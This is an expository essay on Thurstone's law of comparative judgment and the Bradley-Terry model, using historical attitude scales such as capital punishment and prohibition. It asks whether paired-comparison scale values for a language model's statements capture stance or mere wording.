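# Scaling an AI system's stated positions by paired comparison: does the scale measure stance or wording?

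## The question and the method behind it

In paired comparison, a judge sees two items at a time and says which has more of some quality. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the law of comparative judgment, a model that turns many such judgments into numbers on a scale. He soon extended it from weights and handwriting to public controversies. Someone who wants to know where a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, stands on a contested issue can use the same procedure. They collect what the model writes, mix it with other statements on the issue, ask judges which statement in each pair takes the stronger position, and compute a number for each statement, called its scale value.

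Suppose a model, asked about capital punishment, writes on one occasion, "Perhaps, on balance, the death penalty should be abolished for every crime, everywhere," and on another, "Executing people for drug offences is a sickening, barbaric outrage, and it must stop now." Sensible judges could disagree about which statement is more strongly against capital punishment. The first goes further, since it would end every execution, while someone who accepts the second could still want murderers executed. But the first is worded tentatively, and the second is certain and furious. Forcing judges to choose will still produce a scale value for each statement, and it is not obvious what that value measures.

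*Stance* is the position a text or speaker takes on an issue, including its direction (for or against), how far it goes, and how confidently the writer holds it. *Wording* covers the features of a text that an editor could change without changing the stance, such as length, emotive vocabulary and formatting. For example, deleting "sickening, barbaric" from the drug-offence statement changes its wording but not its stance. Hedges, which are phrases such as "perhaps" that lower the expressed certainty of a claim, are harder to classify. Deleting "perhaps" changes the stance if the writer is expressing real doubt, but only the wording if the writer puts it in front of everything. A reader can't tell which is the case from the sentence alone.

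### Attitude and opinion

In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), Thurstone defined an attitude as everything a person feels and thinks about a topic, including fears and prejudices, and an opinion as the verbal expression of an attitude. If a man says that America made a mistake in entering the war against Germany, his statement is an opinion, and the sympathy for Germany that a listener reads into it is the attitude. This distinction differs from the one between stance and wording, because an opinion in Thurstone's sense is a piece of text and has both. Thurstone was interested in attitudes, which he couldn't observe directly, so he used opinions as an index of them.

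Thurstone acknowledged that "the man may be a liar" or may soften what he says out of courtesy. Watching what people do doesn't solve this problem, because a politician can stage a friendly act as easily as a friendly remark. Thurstone therefore argued only that, even when people distort their views on purpose, the scale measures "the attitude which they are trying to make people believe that they have."

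This concession lets researchers scale what a language model expresses without first settling whether the model has attitudes at all, but it also limits what they can conclude. Thurstone added that such scales should be used only where people face little pressure to hide their views. As an example of such pressure, he described a church school that questions its own pupils about the church. A language model whose developer has trained it in how to handle political questions is in something like the pupils' position, and its scale value describes what it expresses under that training.

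Three years later, in *The Measurement of Social Attitudes* (1931), Thurstone narrowed his definition of attitude to "the affect for or against a psychological object", meaning the direction and strength of someone's feeling about a thing, an idea or a policy. Under this definition, two people could hold the same attitude while disagreeing on the facts and acting quite differently. If a scale is meant to measure strength of feeling, then "sickening" and "barbaric" in the opening pair are evidence about it, and calling them mere wording assumes the answer. The same words are noise if the scale is meant to measure how much the writer would change the law.

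Thurstone avoided this kind of ambiguity by fixing the variable before collecting any judgments. For the prohibition of alcohol, he suggested the degree to which the law should restrict a person's liberty to drink. The opinion that prohibition had increased tobacco use would not belong on that scale, though it concerns prohibition. The choice of variable also matters for the opening pair of statements on capital punishment. The abolition statement is clearly the more extreme on a scale from no executions to executions for many crimes, but the drug-offence statement could reasonably be judged more extreme on a scale of hostility to executions. Judges asked only which statement is "stronger" have to choose the scale themselves, and they may not all choose the same one.

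### How Thurstone collected his judgments

The cleanest use of the method was Thurstone's study of crimes, *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. He gave the pairs to 266 students at the University of Chicago, with a sheet of definitions because some students in earlier trials had not known all the terms. The students underlined the offence in each pair that they thought more serious, guessing if they had to.

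The distances between crimes on the scale come from how much the students disagreed. If 90 per cent of judges call one crime worse than a second, and only 55 per cent call the second worse than a third, the first two must be further apart than the second and third. About three quarters of the students, for instance, thought forgery more serious than bootlegging. The resulting values depend on the judges as well as the crimes. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs to 260 students some seventy years later and got values that correlated with the originals at 0.51, with bootlegging the clearest outlier.

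In a companion study, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone asked 239 undergraduates to judge 210 pairs drawn from 21 national, racial and religious groups. He meant it as a hard test, since the students differed widely in background and their answers were full of prejudice. The scale values still reproduced the observed percentages to within about three points on average. When he repeated 21 of the pairs in the same questionnaire, the two sets of answers differed by about two points, so little of the misfit could be attributed to the model.

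Paired comparison was harder to use with statements of opinion, mainly because there are so many of them. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 19 crimes make 171 pairs but 100 statements make 4,950. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Opinion* (1928), called paired comparison the ideal way to collect the votes but ruled it out "because of fatigue of the subjects", although his 13 statements about prohibition made only 78 pairs. Instead, he asked 200 people to rank the statements from most to least in favour of prohibition, and worked out from each ranking which statement would have won each pair.

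For larger pools, Thurstone had two or three hundred people each sort 80 to 100 statements, printed on cards, into eleven piles running from one extreme to the other. Only the two end piles and the neutral middle pile had labels. A statement's scale value was the median of its placements. Thurstone treated widely scattered placements as a sign that a statement was ambiguous, which counted against keeping it. He did not ask the sorters what they believed.

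The scale of attitude toward the movies combined these procedures. Ruth Peterson and Thurstone used it as their worked example in *Motion Pictures and the Social Attitudes of Children* (1933), a study of the effect of films on children. They report that 25 carefully chosen people first sorted 258 statements into eleven piles. The researchers kept 100 of these statements and divided them among ten envelopes of 15, with neighbouring envelopes sharing some statements. Two hundred people then ranked the statements in every envelope. Each ranking of 15 statements implies 105 pairwise judgements, from which the researchers computed the distances between statements. They used the shared statements to join the ten short scales into one.

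Ranking statements cannot fully replace comparing them in pairs. Someone who judges pairs one at a time can call statement A stronger than B, B stronger than C, and C stronger than A. This circle is a sign that the judge is using more than one standard, perhaps the breadth of the claim for one pair and its vehemence for the next. Putting all the statements in a single order rules out circles, so it hides this inconsistency.

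The instructions for the movies scale asked judges to disregard their own attitude, imagine a person who endorsed the statement, and estimate how strongly that person would favour the movies. Judges could therefore use anything that reveals something about the speaker as evidence, including an angry adjective or a cautious "perhaps". A judge who follows these instructions exactly will not try to separate the statement's stance from its wording.

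In the 1931 address, Thurstone described a study that scaled text nobody had written for a questionnaire. A Mr. Russell had collected quotations about Germany and France from twenty years of editorials in a large newspaper. Judges sorted the quotations about Germany into eleven piles, from extreme admiration to extreme contempt, and the average for each year fell during the war, as expected. Russell could do this without deciding whether a newspaper has feelings, and a language model's answers are much the same kind of material.

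### The capital punishment statements

Peterson and Thurstone also used a scale of attitude toward capital punishment, on which low values mark opposition and high values mark support. They gave it to 501 schoolchildren in Geneseo, Illinois, before and after a showing of the film *The Valiant*, and the average score barely changed. Seven of the items they print illustrate the range; the one at 5.5 is paraphrased.

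| Scale value | Statement |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | I do not believe in capital punishment under any circumstances. |
| 0.6 | Capital punishment is the most hideous practice of our time. |
| 3.4 | Life imprisonment is more effective than capital punishment. |
| 5.5 | (Paraphrase) The speaker does not care if the death penalty stays or goes. |
| 7.9 | Capital punishment is justified only for premeditated murder. |
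| 9.1 | Capital punishment should be used more often than it is. |
| 9.6 | Capital punishment is just and necessary. |

At the bottom of the scale, the statement rejecting capital punishment "under any circumstances" is rated slightly more extreme than the one calling it the "most hideous practice", so scope counts slightly more than vehemence there. At the top, the call for more executions than the law now carries out has a lower value than the statement that capital punishment is just and necessary. This is odd, because wanting more executions seems the more extreme position. Perhaps judges took "just and necessary" as a sign of deeper conviction. The gap is only half a point, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

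The middle of the scale has a different problem. Because the scale has only one dimension, it gives indifference and ambivalence nearly the same score. The indifferent statement is at 5.5, and "I don't believe in capital punishment but I'm not sure it isn't necessary" is at 5.4. A language model that declines to take a side could likewise receive the same score as one that considers both sides and can't decide.

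It is unclear how these statements got their values. Encyclopedias commonly illustrate the law of comparative judgment with an experiment in which people compared statements about capital punishment in pairs and said which was stronger, but they give no citation, and Thurstone's own writings offer little support for this account. Peterson and Thurstone say they built four of the scales in the film studies specially and borrowed the others with permission. They don't say which group includes the capital punishment scale, and they describe the construction of only the movies scale. In his collected papers, *The Measurement of Value* (1959), Thurstone looks back on the attitude work and mentions "the sorting procedure that we used" for statements. He adds that paired comparison is far more sensitive than statement scales but cannot be applied to as many social issues.

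These works document a list of capital punishment statements with scale values, and a laboratory that obtained such values from sorting statements into piles and from ranking them. None of the works reports an experiment with pairs, though one may have taken place. The encyclopedia story might loosely describe ranks converted into pairs, but that is a guess.

The same book contains an accidental experiment on wording, though an incomplete one, because no judge compared the original statements with the reworded ones. For a scale on the punishment of criminals, Peterson and Thurstone simplified some statements because a school principal worried that the younger pupils would not understand them. "Most prisons are schools of crime" became "In prison many men learn to be worse criminals." All 34 statements have the same scale value in both versions, which suggests that Peterson and Thurstone reused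 the old values. This looks harmless for some statements. But "Even the most vicious criminal should not be harmed" became "Even the very worst criminal should not be mistreated." This edit was meant to change only the wording, but it also changed the stance, since a person can approve of prison or corporal punishment while opposing mistreatment.

### Three questions about one pair

So far the judge's task has been to say which statement is stronger. The same pair can be used to ask two other questions, and researchers have not always distinguished these questions. As early as 1931, a review, *Methods Used for Measuring Public Opinion*, described paired comparison as asking which of two items is "preferable" rather than which is stronger.

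A judge asked which of two statements is stronger has to interpret the text, and the judge's own view should not matter. An opponent and a supporter of capital punishment should agree that "just and necessary" is more favourable to it than "only for premeditated murder". Thurstone assumed that opposed groups would discriminate between statements equally well, but he thought this assumption should be tested.

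Which of two statements a judge agrees with more depends on the judge's own position. In *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), the psychometrician David Andrich explains that a person who compares two statements for strength sets one against the other, while a person who agrees or disagrees sets a statement against his or her own position. When people judge agreement rather than strength, they can give the same answer for opposite reasons. For example, firm opponents and firm supporters of capital punishment will both reject a sentence Andrich uses elsewhere, "I think capital punishment is necessary but I wish it were not," so a bare "disagree" does not reveal which side a person is on.

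In *Hyperbolic Cosine Latent Trait Models for Unfolding Direct Responses and Pairwise Preferences* (1995), Andrich took five statements about capital punishment from a set that others had built by Thurstone's methods. He gave all ten pairs to 41 people in a class on educational measurement, who chose the statement in each pair that was closer to their own view. This study cannot replace the missing experiment, because participants reported what they believed rather than which statement was stronger.

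In the nationality study, students answered the question "Which do you prefer?" by underlining the group they would rather associate with. Users answer the same question when they pick the better of two chatbot answers. A preference may reflect agreement, but it doesn't have to. An opponent of the death penalty may well prefer a calm, well-informed defence of it to a rant against it.

People asked different questions may still answer the same one. In the 1931 address Thurstone described an experiment with 1,500 questionnaires about nationalities, 300 for each of five versions. One version asked whom the student would rather associate with, and the others asked about fellow students, neighbours, business dealings and a sister's marriage. All five produced the same rank order. Thurstone welcomed this, because it meant that the scale measured a general like or dislike. He remarked that a student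 could be halfway through the list and no longer remember which question he was answering. He did expect some questions to produce a different order, such as which nationality is taller. His result is a concern for anyone who wants judges to report the strength of statements regardless of their own sympathies, because a judge asked which of two statements is stronger may, by the fiftieth pair, be underlining the one he likes.

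## The scaling model and what it can separate

The calculation that turns the judges' votes into distances is the same whatever question they have in mind and whatever their reasons for voting. Thurstone's derivation shows where wording can affect the distances and why the usual check on the results won't detect it.

### From impressions to distances

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with the fact that people who repeatedly compare the same two things, such as two handwriting specimens, do not always pick the same one. He concluded that a person's impression of how good a specimen is varies from one look to the next, around a typical impression. He called the impression a discriminal process, and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the answer makes no difference to the model.

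The same applies to statements of opinion. A judge who reads "Capital punishment is justified only for premeditated murder" may notice "justified" on one reading and "only" on the next, and so place the speaker at different points on the line from opposition to support. The statement's scale value is the most common of these impressions. Its spread (Thurstone's "discriminal dispersion") is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically fall from the centre and is large for an ambiguous statement.

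In each comparison, the judge has an impression of each statement and picks whichever seems stronger at that moment. Statement 1 wins if its impression minus that of statement 2 is positive. Over many comparisons, these differences form a bell curve centred on the gap between the two scale values. If the gap is zero, half the curve lies above zero and each statement wins half the time. The larger the gap in statement 1's favour, the more often it wins.

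Researchers run this reasoning backwards. A table of the normal curve converts the observed proportion of wins into z, the number of standard deviations between zero and the centre of the curve. A proportion of 50 per cent gives a z of 0, 69 per cent gives 0.50, and 84 per cent gives 0.99. Multiplying z by the standard deviation of the differences gives the gap. That standard deviation depends on both spreads and on whether the two impressions tend to rise and fall together, so the full law is

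S₁ − S₂ = z × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations of the two impressions.

### What the simpler versions assume

The full formula has too many unknowns to be practical. If every pair had its own correlation, each new proportion would bring a new unknown with it, and no amount of data would be enough. Thurstone therefore described five cases. In Case I one person judges every pair many times and r is the same throughout. This needs at least five items, which supply ten proportions for nine unknowns. Case II replaces the one person with a group whose members judge each pair once. Case III sets r to zero, Case IV also takes the spreads to be nearly equal, and Case V takes them to be exactly equal. Case V reduces the law to

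S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × z

if the unit is the spread of a single statement. In his study of crimes Thurstone used the standard deviation of the differences as the unit, which makes the distance simply z. The worked example below does the same.

Wording can cause problems as early as Case II, which moves from one judge to many. Thurstone thought this move was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. A panel is split in this way if half the judges go by how much the law would change and half by how angry the sentence sounds.

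Setting r to zero is easier to defend. Thurstone pointed out that a judge in a generous mood will overrate both specimens, which makes r positive. In his 1978 paper, Andrich gave each judge a term for mood and showed that subtracting one impression from the other removes that term. So it doesn't matter if a judge finds every statement about capital punishment extreme. But subtraction removes only what affects both statements equally. If one statement contains the word "barbaric" and the other doesn't, the judge's reaction to that word stays in the difference.

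The opposite effect is contrast, in which an impressive specimen makes its neighbour look worse. This makes r negative and exaggerates the distance between them. Thurstone guessed, without testing it, that contrast is weakest when specimens differ in many noticeable ways, so it would affect pieces of handwriting less than lifted weights. If he was right, contrast should have little effect on statements of opinion.

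Case V's assumption of equal spreads is its most doubtful one for statements, and Thurstone recommended that version only for "rather coarse scaling". *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C, in which each spread is 1.5 times the one before. B beats A and C beats B equally often, 71 per cent of the time, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B.

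The same thing could happen with a hedge. If two statements are 1.5 units apart and each has a spread of 1, the stronger one wins about 86 per cent of the time. Suppose the stronger one gains a "perhaps" that some judges read as real doubt and others as a habit of speech, so that its spread doubles but its average impression stays the same. It now wins only 75 per cent of the time, and Case V puts the distance at 0.95, which makes the statement look milder even though it seems just as strong on average. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a method for estimating the spreads and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V, but anyone who applies Case V by default will miss the problem.

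### The Bradley-Terry model

Work with language models mostly uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 and Luce again in 1959, without any account of fluctuating impressions. It gives the probability that statement 1 beats statement 2 as

P = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)]

The distance between two statements is then the natural logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If one statement wins 84 per cent of the time, the odds are 5.25 to 1 and the distance is 1.66. As Andrich explains, this is Case V with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Once the analyst rescales one curve by a factor of about 1.7, the two curves never differ by as much as one percentage point. In both models, adding or removing other statements does not change the distance between two statements.

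The choice of curve matters only for lopsided pairs. When a proportion rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the distance grows by a third on the normal curve and by half on the logistic curve. A unanimous result implies an infinite distance on either curve. Thurstone knew that lopsided proportions are poor evidence about distance, since one or two changed votes can greatly change the estimate. His weighting formula gives a proportion of 99 per cent about a ninth of the weight it gives a proportion of 55 per cent.

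### An arbitrary unit and no natural zero

Adding 10 to every scale value changes none of the distances or predicted proportions, so the judgments can't determine where zero belongs. Thurstone put vagrancy at zero on his scale of crimes because the students thought it the least serious, but they may still have thought it wrong. The unit is also a convention. Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, showed that the only changes to the scale values that are always harmless are linear ones, shifts and stretches like those that convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

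A scale value of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a statement at 2 is not twice as extreme as one at 1. Values from separate studies are also hard to compare, because the unit depends on how inconsistent the judges are. Suppose one panel prefers B to A 84 per cent of the time, and a second panel perceives the same difference but its judgments vary half as much. The second panel will prefer B about 98 per cent of the time, and the two statements will be twice as far apart on its scale. A model's answers on immigration could get more widely spaced values than its answers on capital punishment just because judges found them easier to tell apart.

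The lack of a zero matters most when judging whether a statement is for or against something. If a pool contains only statements against capital punishment, one of them will still rank as the most favourable, though its author opposes every execution. Researchers can locate neutrality by including a statement of indifference, but its value can differ between scales. On the scales that Peterson and Thurstone print, having "no particular love nor hate" has a value of 6.5 for the Chinese and 7.0 for the Germans.

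### Checking whether the distances add up

If statements A, B and C lie in that order on one line, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. *The Measurement of Psychological Value* calls this the additive criterion. Suppose B beats A in 84 per cent of judgments and C beats B in 69 per cent. The normal curve converts these proportions to distances of 0.99 and 0.50, so C should be 1.49 above A and should beat A in about 93 per cent of judgments. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds instead, which gives 11.7 to 1, or 92 per cent.

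This prediction would fail if C beat A only 76 per cent of the time. The direct distance would then be 0.71, which is less than half the predicted distance and even less than the distance from A to B, although C beat B. No arrangement of three points on a line produces these proportions, so Case V and the Bradley-Terry model would both be wrong about these judges, unless the result was due to chance. If 100 different people judged each pair, the shortfall would be about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. With 20 people per pair, it would be about one and a half, which could easily be chance.

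Larger pools allow a more demanding check, because ten statements give 45 proportions and the model has only nine distances with which to reproduce them. Letting the spreads vary makes the check more lenient. The invented 76 per cent would fit the model if C's spread were five times A's and ten times B's, but three statements give too little data to tell whether the spreads really differ that much.

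In his study of crimes, Thurstone computed the scale values, then estimated a separate spread for each crime and used the values and spreads to predict the votes. He predicted that 83 per cent of the students would think seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent did. Some predictions missed by 6 or 7 points and a few by 8 or 9, which he considered acceptable. The predicted order was wrong for one pair, homicide and rape. Comparisons with the other crimes put rape at the top of the scale, but 56 per cent of the students thought homicide worse when they compared the two directly. Thurstone suggested that this might be chance, and a 56 per cent vote among 266 students is only about two standard errors from an even split.

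Critics had complained that the method rests on a bell curve that nobody can observe. The psychologist S. S. Stevens compared it to a "rope trick". Adams and Messick replied that the assumption can be tested, because for some sets of proportions no scale values and spreads will satisfy the equations. They are right in principle, but the normal and logistic curves differ by less than a percentage point, so it would take thousands of judgments on each pair to tell which is correct. In practice, the check tests whether the judgments fit a single line.

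### Why a good fit cannot separate stance from wording

Thurstone and his successors took a good fit as evidence that the scale was sound. *Theory of Attitude Measurement* proposes to "test the validity of the assumed continuum by means of its internal consistency". This test cannot show whether the scale measures stance or wording if judges mix the two in a consistent way.

Suppose that each statement has a position, p, and a degree of vehemence, v, and that judges perceive its strength as p + kv, where k is a constant that says how much vehemence counts. The scale value of each statement is then p + kv. The distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C is

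(p_B + kv_B − p_A − kv_A) + (p_C + kv_C − p_B − kv_B)

B's terms cancel for every value of k, leaving exactly the distance from A to C. Judges therefore pass the check whether they ignore vehemence (k = 0) or consider little else.

The invented statements from the last example could have come about in either of these ways:

| Statement | Scale value | Position if k = 0 | Position if k = 0.5 | Vehemence |
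|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.49 | 2 |

If k is 0, C takes the most extreme position. If k is 0.5, C takes a milder position than B and beats it only because it is angrier, like the statement about drug offences in the opening pair. Both values of k give proportions of 84, 69 and 93 per cent. More judges would make the three scale values more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the two columns of positions.

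The same algebra applies to vehemence and to any other feature that a statement has regardless of what it is compared with. If judges picked the statement that looked longer, with random errors of about the same size throughout, the data would fit well and the scale would measure length. By Adams and Messick's definition, data fit the model if some set of numbers reproduces the proportions, whatever those numbers measure.

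Data that fit the model well can't have come mainly from judges who go by position when two statements clearly differ and use vehemence only to break near-ties. Suppose statement C goes slightly further than B, and B slightly further than A, while A is the angriest and C the calmest. These judges will pick A over B and B over C for their anger, but C over A for its position, because the two small differences add up to a clear one. No single scale can fit all three choices.

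Disagreement among judges about k also worsens the fit, but surprisingly little. Suppose the positions and vehemence are the same as in the k = 0.5 case, but half the panel has a k of 0 and the other half a k of 1. B still beats A 84 per cent of the time, while C now beats B 62 per cent of the time. The model predicts that C will beat A in 90 per cent of judgments, and the true figure is 84. Even with the panel split evenly over whether anger counts, the error is no larger than those Thurstone accepted for crimes.

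Summary measures of fit can be even weaker tests. In the notes to his software for Thurstone scaling, the psychologist William Revelle runs the program on 100 random rankings and remarks that the fit "is practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". Random choices make every proportion close to a half, which is what a scale predicts when all its items are close together. His index compares the squared errors with the squares of the proportions, so an error of five percentage points on a proportion of 50 per cent lowers the score by only 1 per cent.

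To find k, an analyst has to vary the wording while holding the position fixed. If judges compare a calm and a furious version of the same claim, the positions cancel, so any distance between the versions is due to the wording. Suppose the furious version wins 69 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a distance of 0.50. Suppose also that, with tone held constant, extending a demand for abolition from drug offences to all crimes moves a statement 0.99 along the scale. The change in tone then has about half the effect of the change in the demand. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary unit. If the pool includes such pairs, an analyst can give wording its own term in the model.

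Statements collected from ordinary writing are a poor substitute, because people with extreme views may also tend to write angrily, and then p and v rise together. The method also depends on the editor changing the tone without changing the position, and Peterson and Thurstone's simplified statements show how easily this can fail. A large k would not be a fault in a scale meant to measure strength of feeling.

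### Judging strength and endorsing

So far the judges have set aside their own views. If respondents instead pick the statement closer to their own view, the model must place the respondents on the line as well as the statements. In an unfolding model, people tend to accept statements near their own position and reject those too far away on either side. *The application of an unfolding model of the PIRT type* (Andrich, 1988) found this pattern in responses to statements about capital punishment.

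Andrich's 1995 version, the hyperbolic cosine model, derives a choice between two statements from an unspoken reaction to each. A person who would agree with one statement and disagree with the other picks the one they agree with. A person who would agree with both or with neither has no basis for a choice, so the model supposes that they reconsider, and that this leaves the relative chances of the two clear outcomes as they were. In the simplest form, where all statements tolerate the same distance, a person at β prefers statement 1 to statement 2 with probability

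P = cosh(β − δ₂) / [cosh(β − δ₁) + cosh(β − δ₂)]

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the positions of the statements. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is smallest at zero and grows equally in both directions, so the formula favours whichever statement is nearer.

Put a respondent at 0, one statement at 1 and another at 3. The respondent prefers the nearer statement about 87 per cent of the time. Judges who compare the same two statements for strength, using the Bradley-Terry model with the same unit, call the farther one stronger about 88 per cent of the time. The two tasks give almost opposite results from the same pair. For respondents elsewhere on the line, only the preferences change:

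| Respondent's position | Prefers the statement at 3 | Calls the statement at 3 stronger |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | 13% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% |

The case in the last row can mislead the analyst. Andrich proves that as a respondent moves far beyond both statements, the preference formula approaches the Bradley-Terry formula. Preferences from a panel of extreme supporters are therefore indistinguishable from judgments of strength, and those from a panel of extreme opponents look like the same judgments in reverse. The analyst can tell that respondents are reporting agreement only if their positions are spread along the line.

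A panel whose members all hold the same moderate view is no better. For such a panel, Andrich's formula is algebraically a Bradley-Terry model in which each statement's value is −ln cosh(β − δ). The distances add up perfectly, but the scale measures closeness to the panel's own view. If the panel is at 0, statements at −1 and 1 get the same value despite being on opposite sides of it. A single language model asked which of two statements it agrees with may behave much like such a panel. A good fit would then not show how strong the statements are or which side of the model's position they are on.

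Unfolding models can also introduce wording effects. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) examines a widely used one that lets people disagree with a statement "from above" or "from below". This model assumes that people at both extremes will reject a statement, and that rejection grows at the same rate on either side. Because of the first assumption, negating an item can change respondents' estimated positions even if everyone reverses their answers. The paper proposes a model with asymmetric curves that can learn each item's direction from the data.

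Their example doesn't fully fit their argument, because it changes the position as well as the phrasing. They turn "All undocumented immigrants currently living in the U.S. should be required to return" into a statement that none should be. Someone who would send some home and let others stay will reject both versions, so one should not expect the answers simply to reverse.

### The middle of the scale

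In 1928 Thurstone described the middle of an attitude scale as a neutral zone of indifferent attitudes. The middle of the capital punishment scale, which *The Effect of Motion Pictures on the Social Attitudes* credits to Ruth Peterson, also includes people who are not indifferent. Besides the unsure opponent, someone at 5.8, just above indifference at 5.5, does "not believe in capital punishment" but thinks it "not practically advisable to abolish it". In a referendum, the indifferent person might not vote, while this one would reluctantly vote to keep the death penalty.

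Other scales in Peterson and Thurstone have the same crowding. On the prohibition scale, the statement that the law is "absolutely immaterial" to the speaker has a value of 5.5, and the statement that the law has both good and bad results has a value of 5.6. On the punishment of criminals scale, having no opinion is at 5.3, and "Only habitual criminals should be punished" is at 5.5. The last position would be a drastic reform, but judges perhaps placed it in the middle because it supports punishment for some offenders and opposes it for the rest.

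If judges compared indifference with reluctant acceptance and split almost evenly, the model would place the two statements close together. The split could arise because each judge finds the statements about equally favourable to capital punishment and mostly guesses. It could also arise because half the judges go by feeling and always call the reluctant speaker more opposed, while the other half go by policy and always call that speaker more supportive. A single vote from each judge can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same judges again would help, since judges who are guessing would change their answers more often than judges who apply a firm standard.

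The scale also depends on the instructions judges receive. If they are asked which statement is more favourable to capital punishment, indifference falls between opposition and support. If they are asked which statement takes the stronger position in either direction, total rejection and wholehearted support should both rank near the top, with indifference at the bottom. The second scale can't separate strong opponents from strong supporters, but it might separate a speaker with no view from one with conflicting views. A researcher who wants to know which of these a noncommittal answer expresses could ask judges both questions about the same pairs.

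## Tests with human judges of attitude statements

A good fit cannot separate stance from wording, so the evidence has to come from experiments that change something and check whether the scale values move. *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* retells a 1908 observation that people order weights by heaviness but order pieces of music by their own taste. Thurstone's method requires judges to order statements of opinion the way they order weights, so that any competent judge produces much the same order, whatever the judge believes.

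### Ambiguity and irrelevance

Thurstone used two checks to remove bad statements. The first tested for ambiguity, using the piles into which judges had sorted the statements. For each statement, he plotted the percentage of judges who had placed it below each point on the scale. The curve is steep if the judges agree and shallow if they disagree, and the distance between its 25 and 75 per cent points measures how much they disagree. Judges tend to disagree about statements that make two claims at once, and he allowed these only as examples of neutrality when he had nothing better.

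This check detects words that judges read differently, but not words that push every judge the same way. If "hideous" leads all the judges to place a statement two piles further out, the curve moves two piles and stays just as steep.

Dropping ambiguous statements also removes some of the most interesting cases. A statement with a "perhaps" that half the judges read as real doubt is likely to fail the check. Someone building a questionnaire can replace it, but someone who wants to know where a language model stands can't discard the model's awkward answers, because they are part of what is being measured. Keeping one such statement may do little damage to the rest of the scale. *An investigation into perverting influences in category assessment scales* (Swindell, 1972) cites a proof by the statistician Frederick Mosteller that if only one item has an unusual spread, Case V misplaces that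 item but places the others correctly.

Thurstone's second check, for irrelevance, compares judged position with endorsement. He had noticed that two statements with the same scale value could attract very different numbers of endorsements. To find the irrelevant statements, he proposed asking several hundred readers to mark every statement they agreed with. Suppose 260 of them endorse a statement at 4.0. The researcher calculates the share of those 260 who also endorse each other statement, and plots the shares against scale values. If readers respond mainly to position, the share should be high for statements near 4.0 and fall smoothly with distance, to almost zero at 8.0. If the points scatter widely, readers are responding to what he called "subtle and irrelevant meanings".

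This is an early test for effects of wording because it looks for differences in endorsement between statements that judges place at the same position. Two items on the prohibition scale that Peterson and Thurstone print show how it would work. "Prohibition has been tried and has proved a miserable failure" has a scale value of 10.2, and so does "The Eighteenth Amendment should be repealed", which refers to the constitutional amendment behind the ban. Suppose that 60 per cent of readers endorsed the repeal statement and only 35 per cent endorsed the "miserable failure" one. Judges saw no difference in position, so something else would have to explain the gap, and the word "miserable" would be a likely cause.

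The statements about prohibition differ in content as well as tone, and we can't tell from the check which difference matters. Someone who thinks prohibition failed because nobody enforced it could accept the statement about failure and still reject repeal. Thurstone's own example of a bad statement, that war is an incentive to inventive genius, is bad only because of its content, since a pacifist might agree with it as a matter of fact.

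The check also misses wording that affects judges and readers in the same direction. Suppose a statement's angry tone leads judges to give it a more extreme value and also puts off everyone except extreme readers. The people who endorse it will then be the ones its inflated value predicts, so it will pass the check.

### Changing the question

Critics of the nationality study objected that students would have answered differently if the question had been phrased differently. Thurstone responded by testing five versions of the question, including ones about fellow students and neighbours, which he assigned to students at random. The versions produced the same order for 20 nationalities, which is impressive because, with 300 students per version, the margin of error on an evenly split pair is about six percentage points either way.

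Agreement on the order of the items is weaker evidence about the distances between them, because two panels can agree on the order while one puts much larger gaps between the items. The test also varied only the question. Every student saw the same names, such as "Greek" and "Norwegian", which have hardly any wording to change. The experiment shows that a scale can hold up when the question is reworded, but it did not test whether a scale would hold up when the statements are reworded.

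Thurstone thought that the values might well change if students had to say which nationality they would rather have "as a servant", since that question does not bring out their attitude to social equality. This is plausible, but it makes the finding hard to apply elsewhere, because questions count as versions of one question only if they give the same order. A researcher who asks judges which statement is "stronger", "more extreme" or "more opposed" to capital punishment has to find out whether these questions give the same order, like "neighbour" and "fellow student", or different orders, like "neighbour" and "servant". They seem more likely to give different orders when judges compare a calm call to abolish all executions with a furious call to stop some of them.

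### Changing the judges

Thurstone wanted a "crucial experimental test" of his assumption that opposed groups discriminate equally well between statements. He proposed scaling the same statements twice, once with several hundred militarists and once with several hundred pacifists, and comparing the two sets of values.

Hinckley (1932), in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, ran the test on an issue where he expected more emotion, the social position of Black Americans. He spent a year reducing his collection of statements to 114 by removing any that seemed ambiguous or irrelevant. He recruited 850 students, 600 white and 250 Black, to sort the statements into eleven piles. He divided the white students by which of six further statements they endorsed and excluded those who were neutral. He then computed separate scale values for white students hostile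 to Black people, white students favourable to them, and Black students.

The values from the two white groups correlated at 0.98, and those from the hostile white students and the Black students at 0.935. Of the 32 statements Hinckley chose for the finished scale, only one changed rank between the two white groups. He concluded that the sorters' own positions do not affect a carefully made scale, and Thurstone described the three scales as practically identical.

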